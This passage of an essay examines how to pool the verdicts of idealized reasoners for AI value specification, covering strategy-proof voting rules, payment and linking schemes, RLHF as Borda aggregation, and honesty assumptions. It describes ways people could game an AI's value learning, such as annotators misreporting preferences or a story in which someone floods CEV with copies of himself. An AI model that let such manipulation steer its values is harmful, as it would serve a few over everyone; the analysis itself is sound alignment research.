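A designer can therefore build in a cautious default or require near-unanimity for a high figure without giving anyone a reason to misreport. But she can't make the result depend on how far apart the verdicts are. If Dan and Eve had concluded 95 and 100, the plain median would still be 50. If 51 people conclude 60 and 49 conclude 0, the median is 60. Anyone who thinks a combined verdict should reflect those distances will regard this as a loss.

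Strategy-proofness also guarantees a little less than it may seem to. Eve can submit any number from 50 to 100 without changing the result, so if she knows the other reports, she has no reason to lie and no reason to be accurate. If all five submitted 90, no one could change the result alone, even though they all want a lower one. A slight preference for accuracy would be enough to fix this, since each could then switch to an honest report without getting a worse result. This requires much less of Eve's character than being honest when a lie would get her a result she prefers.

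The rule makes a larger demand on preferences, which must have a single peak. Suppose Eve thinks a programme for future generations works only if it gets at least 60 percent, and that anything less is wasted. She likes 60 best, but below 60 she prefers smaller amounts to larger ones, so her preferences have a second peak at 0. By submitting 0 she lowers the median from 50 to 10, which she prefers. Whether reflection would tend to remove such preferences is taken up later.

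### Questions with several dimensions

Few of the questions a designer would ask idealized reasoners are about a single amount. An obvious way to extend the median rule to several amounts is to take the median of each separately. Suppose three participants decide how much to spend on research and on aid. Ada's best plan is 40 for research and 10 for aid, Ben's is 50 and 50, and Cleo's is 80 and 20. If all three report honestly, the medians are 50 for research and 20 for aid.

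Cleo, however, cares above all that the two amounts add up to 100, perhaps because she thinks a smaller programme would achieve nothing. Her honest figure of 20 for aid assumed that research would get 80, but the others' reports hold research down to 50, so the honest result adds up to only 70. If she reports 50 for aid instead, the result is 50 and 50, which she much prefers.

No other rule solves this in general. Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, proved that if participants may have any continuous and convex preferences, every strategy-proof rule for a decision with more than one dimension is dictatorial. Convex means roughly that a mixture of two plans is never worse than the worse of them. This is about the mildest way to extend the idea of a single peak, so almost nothing that Moulin's result gained in one dimension carries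 over to two.

If the designer also assumes that preferences are separable, so that what Cleo wants for aid never depends on what research gets, the median on each dimension is strategy-proof again. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes the strategy-proof rules for one dimension and for several separable ones together. But moral questions can seldom be separated this way. How much to spend on preventing a disaster depends on what else would be lost in it, and how much freedom to leave an AI depends on what goals it will have.

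### Drawing one participant at random

If the designer is willing to leave the outcome partly to chance, she can pick one participant at random and adopt that participant's first choice. Economists call this random dictatorship. A participant's report matters only if she is picked, and then she gets whatever she named, so naming her true favourite is best. This holds for any number of options and any preferences, so no strategy-proof rule applies more widely.

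Gibbard's 1977 paper showed that few other rules are strategy-proof. He counted a rule as strategy-proof only if no participant could raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking, whatever utilities lay behind it. Every such rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one participant's report alone or can produce only two outcomes. If there are at least three options, and any option that everybody ranks first is certain to win, the rule must be a random dictatorship. The designer may give some participants a higher chance of being drawn than others, but to treat them alike she must give each the same chance.

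In the earlier Borda example, where three participants ranked A first and two ranked B first, the draw gives A a 60 percent chance and B a 40 percent chance, which may seem a fair way to settle a disagreement. But the draw can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose a hundred participants each have a different favourite that is worthless to everyone else, and all of them value the same compromise almost as much as their own favourite. The compromise never wins, because nobody ranks it first. Each participant has a 1 percent chance of getting her favourite and a 99 percent chance of getting something worthless to her, although the compromise would have given all of them almost everything they wanted.

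Cederborg's objection to a random draw as the fallback in bargaining is stronger here, because the draw is now the rule itself. When an AI would carry out a decision once and never revise it, getting honest reports is a poor reason to accept even a small chance that someone with monstrous wishes makes that decision.

A rule that chooses a compromise when participants say they rate it highly can reward misreporting. Suppose Ada rates A at 1, B at 0.45 and C at 0, while Cleo rates C at 1, B at 0.8 and A at 0. The designer picks B if B's two ratings add up to more than 1, and otherwise picks Ada or Cleo at random to decide. Honest ratings add up to 1.25, so B wins. Ada would prefer the random draw, which is worth 0.5 to her on average, so she rates B at 0 to force it. On average, she gains 0.05 and Cleo loses 0.3.

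The economist Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that this problem remains even when participants submit full utilities instead of rankings. With at least three options and no restriction on the utilities, a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity must still be a random dictatorship, so it ignores everything in the ratings except each participant's favorite option. Strength of preference matters in a proposal such as CEV, but no lottery that meets these conditions can use people's own reports of it.

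### Charging participants for their influence

A rule can use the strength of people's preferences if exaggerating costs them something. Between 1961 and 1973, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a method that charges each participant for the loss her report imposes on the others. Suppose Ada values option X at 5 units of money, Ben values X at 2, and Cleo values Y at 6, and each values the other option at 0. X wins because it has the higher total, 7 against 6.

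| Participant | Best total for the others if she or he were absent | Their total now that X has won | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 (Y would win) | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 (Y would win) | 5 | 1 |
| Cleo | 7 (X would win) | 7 | 0 |

In symbols, if vⱼ(x) is participant j's stated value for option x, and x* is the option with the highest total, then participant i pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*).

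Ada can't affect the first part of her payment, because it depends only on what the others report. After paying, she is left with her value for the winning option plus the others' stated values for it, minus that first part. If she reports honestly, the rule picks the option that maximizes this sum. If she claims 100 instead of 5, X still wins and she still pays 4. If she claims 3, Y wins, and she avoids paying 4 but loses an option worth 5 to her. Cleo could win by claiming 8, but she would then pay 7 for an option worth 6 to her.

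The method has drawbacks. Somebody must take the payments out of the group, because refunding them can reward false claims. If the designer returned them in equal shares, Cleo could claim 6.9 for Y and still lose. Her claim would raise Ada's payment to 4.9 and Ben's to 1.9, increasing her own share of the refund from about 1.7 to about 2.3. The method also fails when members collude. If Ada and Ben both claim 100 for X, neither changes the outcome alone, so both pay nothing. With the same claims, they would win even if Y were worth 150 to Cleo.

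The more basic difficulty is deciding what idealized reasoners would pay with. The method needs something that each participant values apart from the outcome, and at a steady rate. Idealized reasoners are hypothetical, so they have no money. The designer could charge the actual Ada, but this would restrain the idealized Ada only if she cared about the actual Ada's wealth. It would also give the most influence to the people who least mind losing money. Taking away comfort or time to think has a similar defect, because a participant who has concluded that an outcome is morally required might put up with almost any discomfort to bring it about.

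A reasoner who would give up part of a moral conclusion to keep tokens is no longer an idealized version of Ada, who doesn't want tokens, so the designer can't simply stipulate that participants want them. Influence over other decisions looks like a better incentive, since participants already care about those decisions. But they value that influence only for the outcomes it lets them bring about, so the designer has to treat all the decisions together as one large procedure.

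### Linking many decisions

In their 2007 paper *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein gave each participant a budget of reports to encourage honesty, so that claiming a strong preference on one question meant giving up the claim on another.

Suppose Ada and Ben face twenty yes-or-no decisions. Each decision is worth 3 to a participant who cares strongly about it and 1 to a participant who doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. If they could mark any number of decisions as strong, both would mark all twenty, so the designer requires each of them to mark exactly ten. When they disagree on a decision, whoever marked it as strong gets their way, and a coin toss settles it if both or neither did.

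A strong mark now raises Ada's chance of winning by one half wherever Ben disagrees with her, and does nothing where he agrees. If she can't tell where he disagrees, every mark is equally likely to help, so she does best to put her ten marks on decisions worth 3 to her. Sometimes she will by chance have twelve such decisions, and she will have to mark two of them as weak. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that these forced misreports shrink toward zero as a share of all reports as the number of linked decisions grows, and that the results approach an efficient outcome chosen by the designer.

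Their proof assumes that the decisions are independent copies of one problem, that their values simply add up, and that the designer knows in advance how often each kind of preference occurs. Idealized reasoners may not fit these assumptions. Someone who finds that suffering matters more than she had thought will change her answers to many questions at once. And a designer who consults idealized reasoners to learn what they would conclude doesn't know in advance how often they would conclude it. A participant who sincerely finds all twenty questions grave would have to say that half of them are not.

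Honesty here also depends on what participants know about each other. Suppose Ada learns that Ben agrees with her about a decision worth 3 to her and disagrees about one worth 1. She moves her strong mark from the decision worth 3 to the one worth 1, gaining half a unit on average and losing nothing. An idealized Ada who knew everything the AI knows could do this throughout the list. So the budget gives participants good reason to be honest while they are unsure of one another's verdicts, but it isn't strategy-proof.

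### Why the revelation principle does not widen the choice

The revelation principle, a general result in economics, seems to go further. It extends the earlier argument about clerks from dominant strategies to whatever strategies participants would settle on under a procedure. Each clerk asks a participant for her verdict and plays her strategy for her. She would gain nothing by lying to him, so the new procedure has an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, with the same outcome as the original.

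With averaging, for example, a designer can ask for honest positions and apply Renault and Trannoy's equilibrium formula herself. This formula is one of Moulin's rules, with phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, so each reasoner does best by being honest, whatever the others do. That is more than the revelation principle guarantees. But because the formula builds in the exaggeration, the result is 50, as it was when everyone exaggerated, and not 35, the average of the verdicts.

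The designer does learn the five true verdicts, as long as she does nothing else with them. If the participants expected her to average them afterwards, they would go back to exaggerating. (Announcing one rule and using another is a way of hiding the rule, which a later section discusses.)

For open questions with three or more outcomes, the principle supports the pessimist. The clerks need a strategy to play, and if participants have dominant strategies, honesty is dominant in the new procedure too. But Gibbard's theorem shows that participants can't all have dominant strategies unless one of them is a dictator. If their strategies are only best replies to what they expect of each other, the clerks must know those expectations, and honesty is best only while the others are honest too. Any procedure has an honest counterpart with the same outcome, so a designer who finds no honest rule with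 the outcomes she wants can also stop looking for a cleverer procedure that would produce them.

### What honesty costs in AI preference learning

Developers of language models already pool the judgments of many people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses. The developers fit a reward model, a function that scores responses to predict these comparisons, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The annotators are ordinary people rather than idealized reasoners, but researchers have worked out most exactly for this setting what developers would give up by using a strategy-proof rule.

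Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree and the reward model can't tell them apart, the standard method ranks responses by Borda count. The Borda score of a response is the share of comparisons it wins against the other responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the idea back to earlier work on paired comparisons and give a short proof. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each response any score. At the best fit, the predicted win rate of each response y equals its actual one:

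Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The right-hand side rises with the reward r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that annotators may therefore gain by misreporting, as voters can under the Borda count. Many developers first replace the annotators' divided answers with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The impossibility theorem also covers the Copeland rule once a tie-break makes it return a single winner.

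*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) constructs small cases in which a labeler gains by misreporting under methods designed for people who disagree. In one, policy *a* (a policy is a way for the AI to behave) supplies half a unit of each of two features, while policy *b* supplies three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. The first labeler values only the first feature, and the second labeler values only the second. If both report honestly, *a* wins with a total value of 1, against ¾ for *b*. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as she likes the first, the stated total for *a* falls to ½, so *b* wins and she gets ¾ instead of ½. In another case, a single labeler claims to care a great deal about a feature that nobody actually cares about but that accompanies her favourite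 policy, and the group loses almost all the value available to it.

They also proved a limit on what any strategy-proof method can do, measuring welfare as the average of the labelers' rewards. With k labelers, the worst-case expected loss is at least (k − 1)/k, so the method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1 percent with a hundred labelers. The proof turns preferences over AI behaviour into votes, and for methods that use chance it relies on a case like the hundred participants with a neglected compromise. Many real groups would do far better than this worst case, but a designer who insists on honesty and can assume nothing about people's preferences beforehand cannot guarantee a better result.

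To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions. Each labeler's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the policies must allow the AI to set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her comparisons, by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights behind her reports.
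3. Find all the medians, feature by feature, that are consistent with these regions.
4. Choose the policy whose worst result across those medians is best.

If the method could see the reported weights directly, it would be exactly strategy-proof. Because the AI can set each feature independently, the best policy pushes a feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when the weight is negative. In effect, each feature becomes a majority vote between more and less, and nobody can gain by voting against her own preference. With estimated weights, errors can flip a sign and leave a small incentive to misreport. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is at most

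constant × κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κᵢ is larger when labeler i's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The loss in welfare, if everyone is honest, is at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ)/k) + constant × k κ* √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, taking the labeler for whom this is worst. More comparisons per labeler shrink the incentive to lie and the part of the loss that depends on n. The rest of the loss comes from using a median in place of an average, and its bound shrinks as labelers are added because the proof has the median close in on the mean.

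That last step needs some caution, because the median and the mean can have opposite signs however many labelers there are. Suppose 60 percent of labelers give a feature a weight of +1 and 40 percent give it −2. The median is +1 and the mean is −0.2, so the method would maximize a feature that does more harm than good overall. A designer would most want to know how strongly people feel in cases like this, where a mild majority disagrees with an intense minority.

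Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set estimation aside and ask which rules are strategy-proof when utilities are weighted sums of known features. They consider a model that answers many two-option queries and add up its effects on each person. Deciding each query by counting participants' preferred answers is strategy-proof, as long as extra support for an answer never makes it less likely to be chosen. Random dictatorship is one such rule, and a single model can reproduce its expected effects by answering at random with the right probabilities. Gibbard's 1977 result leaves fewer strategy-proof rules because it allows any preferences, whereas with linear utilities a person's preferred answer to one query doesn't depend on the answers to the others.

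In the worst case, random dictatorship can still lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable welfare, again because of minorities with intense preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared it with the welfare-maximizing rule on people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, and found that it lost only a limited fraction of welfare. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the language-model data ended up worse off under random dictatorship than if the model had answered at random. This also happened under ordinary RLHF and the welfare-maximizing rule, so the incentive for honesty wasn't the cause.

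They also found that ordinary RLHF becomes strategy-proof in the limit where annotators always label the option they prefer, provided that the mix of queries in training matches the mix in use. This is compatible with the Borda result because their model answers each query at random, with probabilities that reflect the labels, while the Borda problem arises when training pushes a model towards the single highest-scoring response. When labels are noisy, annotators again gain by exaggerating. For example, someone whose honest labels would favour a response 60 percent of the time does better to favour it every time.

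Another way to reward honesty is to check the answers. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give more weight to workers whose earlier reports proved accurate, for example when road sensors later confirm a traffic jam. They proved that workers then report truthfully, and that the total shortfall from not knowing the most accurate worker in advance grows with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas under the median it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The method depends on a fact that the platform can look up afterwards, and there is no such independent fact where the verdicts of idealized reasoners define what is right.

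Designers can also train a neural network to find a rule that leaves little to gain from misreporting. An and Du (2026) review this approach, mainly for auctions, in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. During training, a search program looks for profitable misreports, and the training process penalizes the network for each one found. An and Du warn that a weak search underestimates the possible gain, so a rule can look safe in training and fail against a stronger search. This is a serious problem for a rule meant for idealized reasoners, who may well be better at finding profitable misreports than the program that tested the rule.

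## The case that idealized reasoners would be honest or need not be asked

Mechanism designers assume that people will misreport when they benefit from it, which makes sense for taxpayers and bidders. But idealized reasoners are hypothetical, and the designer of the hypothetical has some control over what they are like and how anyone learns what they think. An AI might learn their verdicts without asking. If it does ask, they might tell the truth because the designer stipulates that they do, because they are honest people, or because each expects the others to decide as she does.

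### Reading a verdict instead of asking for it

Under CEV, Fred submits nothing, so he has nothing to falsify. The AI might still misinterpret what he wants, but not because he lied. Yudkowsky remarks that people don't have a little display on the back of the neck that shows their volition. The designer therefore has to specify a procedure that takes Fred's brain state, adds other things the AI knows, and produces an interpretation of what he wants.

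Some proposals can't use this defence as they stand, because HCH ends with an answer Hugh writes and Christiano's 2012 scheme ends with an output the virtual human chooses. A designer could add a step in which the AI ignores what Hugh writes and looks for his verdict in his brain. That would require a way to recognize a verdict in a brain, and specifying a person by inputs and outputs was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that problem. Hugh would also still depend on his copies' written answers.

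Even when an AI reads verdicts, people can change beforehand what it will find. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, the cryptographer Wei Dai tells a story set in 2045, a week before an organization is due to run CEV on all of humanity. Dr. Evil can scan brains and store digital copies of people, but he has room for only a few hundred. He notices that a trillion identical copies of himself would compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI counts identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a unique experience before archiving it. If the AI then weights everyone equally, the rest of humanity has less than 1 percent of the total weight.

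Nobody in the story lies. The AI reads a trillion minds correctly, and each of them really does want what Dr. Evil wants.

Readers of the post suggested several repairs, including counting only people alive before some cut-off date. A critic asked why the date should be 2000 and not 1900, given that some groups grew faster than others in between, and why those gains were more legitimate than Dr. Evil's. A fair answer is that the earlier groups weren't trying to influence CEV, so any date before the idea became known would do. But the AI would then have to ignore everyone born later and reconstruct the minds of the rest as they were at that date.

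Another fix was to give similar minds less weight, so that a trillion near-copies count for little more than one person. This would also reduce the influence of any large community whose members think alike and increase that of eccentrics. One reader compared it to an election in which each party gets one vote, however many supporters it has.

The writer Scott Alexander suggested that the AI could commit to destroying the copies of anyone who tried the trick, which would deter people and so increase utility. Wei Dai asked whose utility he meant, since destroying the copies doesn't increase the total if they make up 99 percent of it. Alexander agreed and withdrew the idea. Any AI that takes its values from what it reads has this problem, because it has no other values to reject a rigged reading with.

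JGWeissman, another reader, proposed that the AI first consult a small group of moral philosophers about how to weight everyone else. Someone objected that this would only move the problem to the choice of philosophers. JGWeissman replied that the philosophers would not be negotiating for their preferred outcome, and that the AI could ask them whether an arrangement was fair and get honest answers. A third reader thought the AI might as well ask everybody, since Dr. Evil's copies would honestly reply that they didn't care about fairness. Vladimir Nesov answered by imagining a copy who honestly believes it would be fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe, aל case in which honest answers would give no protection.

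Mitchell Porter objected to the premise, arguing that the AI should study how human beings make decisions in general and derive from that both its principles and its method of combining people's wishes. This would not require it to examine every brain, and the number of copies would hardly matter. But the approach works only if human minds have enough in common to yield one answer, and in that case there is little need for pooling.

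A person can also work on her own mind. Yudkowsky gives a wish more weight when people hold it with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and gives opposition less weight when it is muddled. If Ada knows this years in advance, she has a reason to avoid books that might unsettle her and to spend time with people who share her convictions. The AI would later correctly find that her wish is strong and unmuddled. Yudkowsky does include a filter, under which the AI counts only the desires that a person would want it to count. In one of his examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and the AI ignores this desire because Fred would repudiate the hatred on reflection. The filter is less likely to exclude a fervour that Ada cultivated on purpose and is proud of.

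Extrapolation might still undo some of her work, because an Ada who knew more would know about the books she had avoided. Changing one's convictions is also slow and unreliable compared with writing 100 instead of 60. So reading verdicts makes manipulation much harder, at least for a person who can't copy herself. But it also introduces a danger that asking doesn't, as another reader of Wei Dai's post pointed out. The AI has to examine people's brains to learn human values, and it is supposed to be unsafe until it has learned them. Someone replied that it could begin with a rough guess and improve it by reading and conversation, but it would then be relying on what people say in the early stages.

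### Voters that cannot lie

Some philosophers run imaginary votes without worrying about strategic voting. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what a person should do when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. They treat each theory as a voter and weight its vote by how likely she thinks it is to be true. They recommend the Borda count when the theories only rank the options and don't specify how much better one is than another.

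In one of their cases, a manager called Jason has to hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other chance of work, B is the best qualified, and C comes from a poor background but has other offers. Jason divides his credence among three moral views.

| Moral view | Jason's credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of virtue theory | 30% | A, B, C |
| A form of non-consequentialism | 30% | B, C, A |
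| A form of consequentialism | 40% | C, A, B |

The credence-weighted Borda scores are 110 for C, 100 for A and 90 for B, so Jason should hire C. A person with 30 percent of the votes and the virtue theorist's ranking would do better to submit B, A, C. B would then beat C, which she ranks below B, by 120 to 110.

Voting theorists often recommend Condorcet methods, which elect any option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, partly because they give voters fewer opportunities to gain by lying. MacAskill and his co-authors give this advantage no weight in the case of moral uncertainty. Jason knows which theories he has some credence in and how each ranks the applicants, so stated and true preferences can't differ. They reject Condorcet methods because, when a person becomes more confident in a theory, the recommended option can become worse according to that same theory.

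Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. They use it to redescribe other approaches, such as choosing the option most likely to be permissible, which is like approval voting. Another approach, maximizing expected choice-worthiness, adds up how good an option is according to each theory, weighted by credence. This is like range voting, in which voters score every option and the highest total wins. Both comparisons require a ban on strategic voting and on deals. Otherwise a delegate in the range vote would have reason to push its scores to the ends of the scale, and the totals would no longer measure choice-worthiness. In the parliament that Newberry and Ord favour, delegates may bargain and trade votes, which makes them much more like people. To deal with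 the incentive to misrepresent preferences there, they suggest a further stipulation about what the delegates know.

Sincerity is harder to stipulate for a simulated person than for a theory. A theory's ranking is part of what makes it that theory, so someone who knows the theory only has to look up the ranking. A simulated person such as Ada, however, could have one ranking and report another. If the idealized Ada would misreport, a designer who stipulates that she wouldn't is no longer consulting the idealized Ada.

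How much that matters depends on why she would misreport. If she would do it out of a petty wish to win, removing the wish seems no worse than correcting her arithmetic, and Ada herself might ask for it. But she may have concluded after long reflection that people should misstate their views when enough is at stake. That would be one of the moral conclusions the designer wanted to learn. Removing it could also change others that depend on it, such as her views on promises or on harming one person to save several.

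A designer could instead define the standard as what Ada would say if she answered sincerely. This specifies which hypothetical answer counts without changing her character. It seems acceptable as a definition of what is right, because nobody has to carry it out. But an AI built to follow this standard would have to check that a simulated Ada answered sincerely by comparing her answer with her verdict, and if it can find her verdict, it doesn't need her answer.

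### Honesty that survives idealization

Perhaps there is no need to stipulate that idealized reasoners are honest, because people are honest enough already. Idealizing people does not take away their integrity, and experiments suggest that people are more honest than economists long assumed.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a participant rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the result, and gets more money for some results than for others. The experimenters can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can tell how much lying there was overall by comparing the reports with the known odds. If a die pays one dollar per spot, honest reports average 3.5, and the average would be 6 if everyone reported a six. Participants gave up about three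 quarters of what they could have gained by lying, which is equivalent to an average report of about 4.1 with this die.

The results extend beyond students in a laboratory. Abeler, Becker and Falk telephoned a representative sample of Germans at home and gave them a strong financial incentive to misreport something that only they could see. The reports were very close to what full honesty would have produced.

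To find out why people behave this way, Abeler and colleagues compared the predictions of various explanations and ran new experiments to tell them apart. The explanation that fitted best combined two motives, wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest. The first clearly carries over to a hypothetical person who will never meet anyone afterwards. The second might too, if she knows that the AI can inspect her thoughts. Idealization could also strengthen both motives, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people as "more the people we wished we were", and many people wish they were more honest.

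The experiments tempted people with modest sums for themselves, however. A participant in a pool of moral verdicts faces a different temptation, because she would be lying for what she thinks is right. Take Eve, who can raise the average share for future generations from 35 percent to 43 by submitting 100 instead of 60. If she puts the value of each percentage point at s, and the badness of lying at c, she exaggerates whenever

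8s > c.

The corresponding gain in the die experiments is a few dollars, whereas here it is the welfare of everyone who comes after Eve. However large c is, a large enough s outweighs it, so Eve stays honest only if she thinks that no good result can justify a lie. Immanuel Kant held this view even about lying to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is, but few philosophers have agreed. Someone who has reflected at length and takes morality very seriously may be more willing to misreport than an ordinary person who just feels uncomfortable about lying.

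Eve may even think that misreporting makes the result more faithful to the verdicts. Suppose she learns that Ben, who concluded 10, will submit 0, lowering the average of the five reports from 35 to 33. She can restore the honest average of 35 by submitting 70 instead of 60. If Ben submits 0 only because he expects Eve to exaggerate, both are misreporting in self-defence.

Honesty can also leave an honest minority worse off. If Dan and Eve honestly report 55 and 60 while the other three remain strategic, the average settles at 43 instead of 50, further from what both of them want. The evidence that people lie little on average should therefore only partly reassure a designer, because a few people may still lie as much as they can, and under this rule they would take influence from the rest.

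A much weaker kind of honesty can be useful if the designer builds the procedure around it. Dutta and Sen (2012), in *Nash implementation with partially honest individuals*, call a person partially honest if she prefers to tell the truth unless lying would get her an outcome she likes even slightly better.

Dutta and Sen consider participants who know one another's true rankings and a designer who does not. The designer wants a procedure in which every Nash equilibrium produces the outcome that a given rule, such as the Borda count, would select from the true rankings. They proved that with three or more participants, at least one of them partially honest, such a procedure exists for any rule that satisfies No Veto Power, which means that the rule selects an option whenever all participants, or all but one, rank it first. The Borda count has this property with five participants and three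 options, because an option with four first places gets at least 8 points and no other option can then get more than 6.

In rough outline, a standard construction in this literature has each of the five participants submit a list of everyone's rankings, along with an option and a whole number. If at least four lists match, the designer applies the Borda count to the matching list. If not, whoever wrote the highest number gets the option she named.

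In the earlier example, Ada, Ben and Cleo rank the options A, B, C, while Dan and Eve rank them B, C, A. B wins on the true rankings. If all five submit the same list, correct except that it gives Ada's ranking as A, C, B, then A wins. Nobody can change the outcome alone, because the other four lists would still match. The false list would therefore be an equilibrium if participants cared only about the outcome. But if Dan is partially honest, he switches to the true list, since this leaves the outcome unchanged. Eve can then submit a list of her own, naming B and writing a very high number, which leaves only three matching lists. Agreement on the false list is therefore not an equilibrium, while agreement on the true list remains one because nobody gains by departing from it.

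So a little honesty in one participant can achieve what a great deal of honesty could not under averaging. Dutta and Sen extended the result to a case where there is only a small chance that a participant is partially honest. The result doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because honesty here is a participant's best reply when the others are honest, not the best strategy whatever they do.

Two weak points matter for idealized reasoners. One is that Nash equilibrium protects only against people who act alone. If Ada and Ben both abandon the true list, only three lists match, and either of them can name A and write a high number. Reasoners who are good at predicting each other might coordinate this way without communicating.

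The other weak point is that Dan has to care about stating Ada's ranking correctly as well as his own. If he feels bound to tell the truth only about himself, he has no reason to correct the false list, because it describes him accurately. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2018), in *Treading a fine line*, studied how well Dutta and Sen's result holds up under such narrower standards of honesty, where each person may care about the truth for some people and some pairs of options but not for others.

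Dutta and Sen also have a stronger result that doesn't need the contest over numbers. If everyone is partially honest and the setting is separable, the designer can implement any rule that picks a single outcome, and each participant does strictly better by telling the truth, whatever the others do. Separable means roughly that the designer can make one participant worse off without affecting the others, for example by fining her. A pooled verdict gives everyone the same outcome, so the designer again has to find something that idealized reasoners would mind losing.

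### When similar reasoners decide alike

Even participants without scruples may have a reason to be honest. If Eve expects the others to reason as she does, she can't assume that they will stay honest while she exaggerates.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* develops this idea from a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter asking them to choose whether to cooperate or defect. A person who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and a person who defects gives herself $5. Each person cares only about her own money.

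| What happens | Payoff to you |
|---|---|
| You defect and the other 19 cooperate | $43 |
| All 20 cooperate | $38 |
| All 20 defect | $5 |
| You cooperate and the other 19 defect | $0 |

Whatever the others do, you are $5 better off if you defect. But suppose the letter adds that the organizer chose the participants because they think alike about problems of this kind. If the other 19 were exact copies of you in the same situation, they would do whatever you did, so you would in effect be choosing between $38 and $5. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. If your cooperating raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by p, you expect 19 × $2 × p more from them, which exceeds the $5 you give up once p is above about 13 percentage points.

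Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because your choice doesn't cause anyone else's. Oesterheld accepts it and argues that people with different goals can still be similar in how they decide, as a pool of verdicts would require. Copies of one person who had read different books might fit this description well, since they could disagree about morality but still think about strategy in the same way.

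Whether the reasoning leads such participants to be honest depends on whether they prefer everyone being honest to everyone being strategic.

| Rule and participants | Everyone honest | Everyone strategic | Who prefers the honest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count: three rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A | B | C | All five |
| Average: best points 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 50 | Nobody |
| Average: best points 0, 10, 50, 55, 60 | 35 | 50 | Ada and Ben |

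Superrationality helps most in the Borda example. Ada gains only if she misranks alone. All five like C less than B, so if they expect to decide alike, they all do best to rank honestly.

With best points of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the result is the same whether everyone reports honestly or everyone misreports strategically. A slight dislike of lying would then be enough to make each participant honest, provided that she expects the others to match her choice. Without that expectation, she has a reason to misreport, because being honest alone moves the result away from her best point.

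In the remaining case, Eve prefers 50, the result when everyone exaggerates, to 35. Telling her that everybody else will exaggerate if she does therefore gives her no reason to stop. Ada would like everyone to be honest, but she can't bring this about by her own choice if Eve's interests lead Eve to exaggerate.

Correlation between participants' choices would support honesty in the Borda example, but it can also encourage exaggeration. Suppose there are a hundred participants, the honest average is 35, and forty of them have concluded 60. If one of the forty submits 100 instead, she raises the average by only 0.4 points, and she may well decide that this isn't worth a lie. If she believes that the other 39 will do as she does, she expects to raise it by 16 points, which gives her a much stronger reason to exaggerate.

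Participants may also have less reason to cooperate if they know a lot about each other. Oesterheld notes that people usually have other evidence about what someone will do, which makes their own choice less informative. An idealized Eve who knows everything the AI knows may already know what Dan will submit, in which case she learns nothing new about his decision from her own. Oesterheld answers that a good decision procedure should be updateless, which roughly means following the policy that would have looked best before learning such particulars. If idealized reasoners agreed with him, their knowledge of each other would not destroy the reason to cooperate. Whether they would agree is about as uncertain as their answer to any other question.

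Reasoners who cooperate may also misreport their verdicts. Oesterheld recommends that those who cooperate in this way all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose the five participants with best points of 0, 10, 50, 55 and 60 use equal weights, and each loses one unit for every point between the result and their own best point. The total loss is 120 if the result is 35 but only 105 if it is 50, so they would arrange their reports to average 50. If each loss instead grows with the square of the distance, 35 is the best result and honest reports achieve it. Whether the five report truthfully when they cooperate fully therefore depends on how their losses grow with distance.

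## The case for hiding the pooling rule from participants

Eve submits 100 instead of 60 because she knows that the designer will average the reports. Without that knowledge, she couldn't work out that 100 serves her better. The designer could therefore use *shielding*, which means designing the idealization so that participants do not know the pooling rule, or do not know that anyone pools their reports. Unlike stipulating that Eve is sincere, shielding leaves her character unchanged, including her cleverness and determination.

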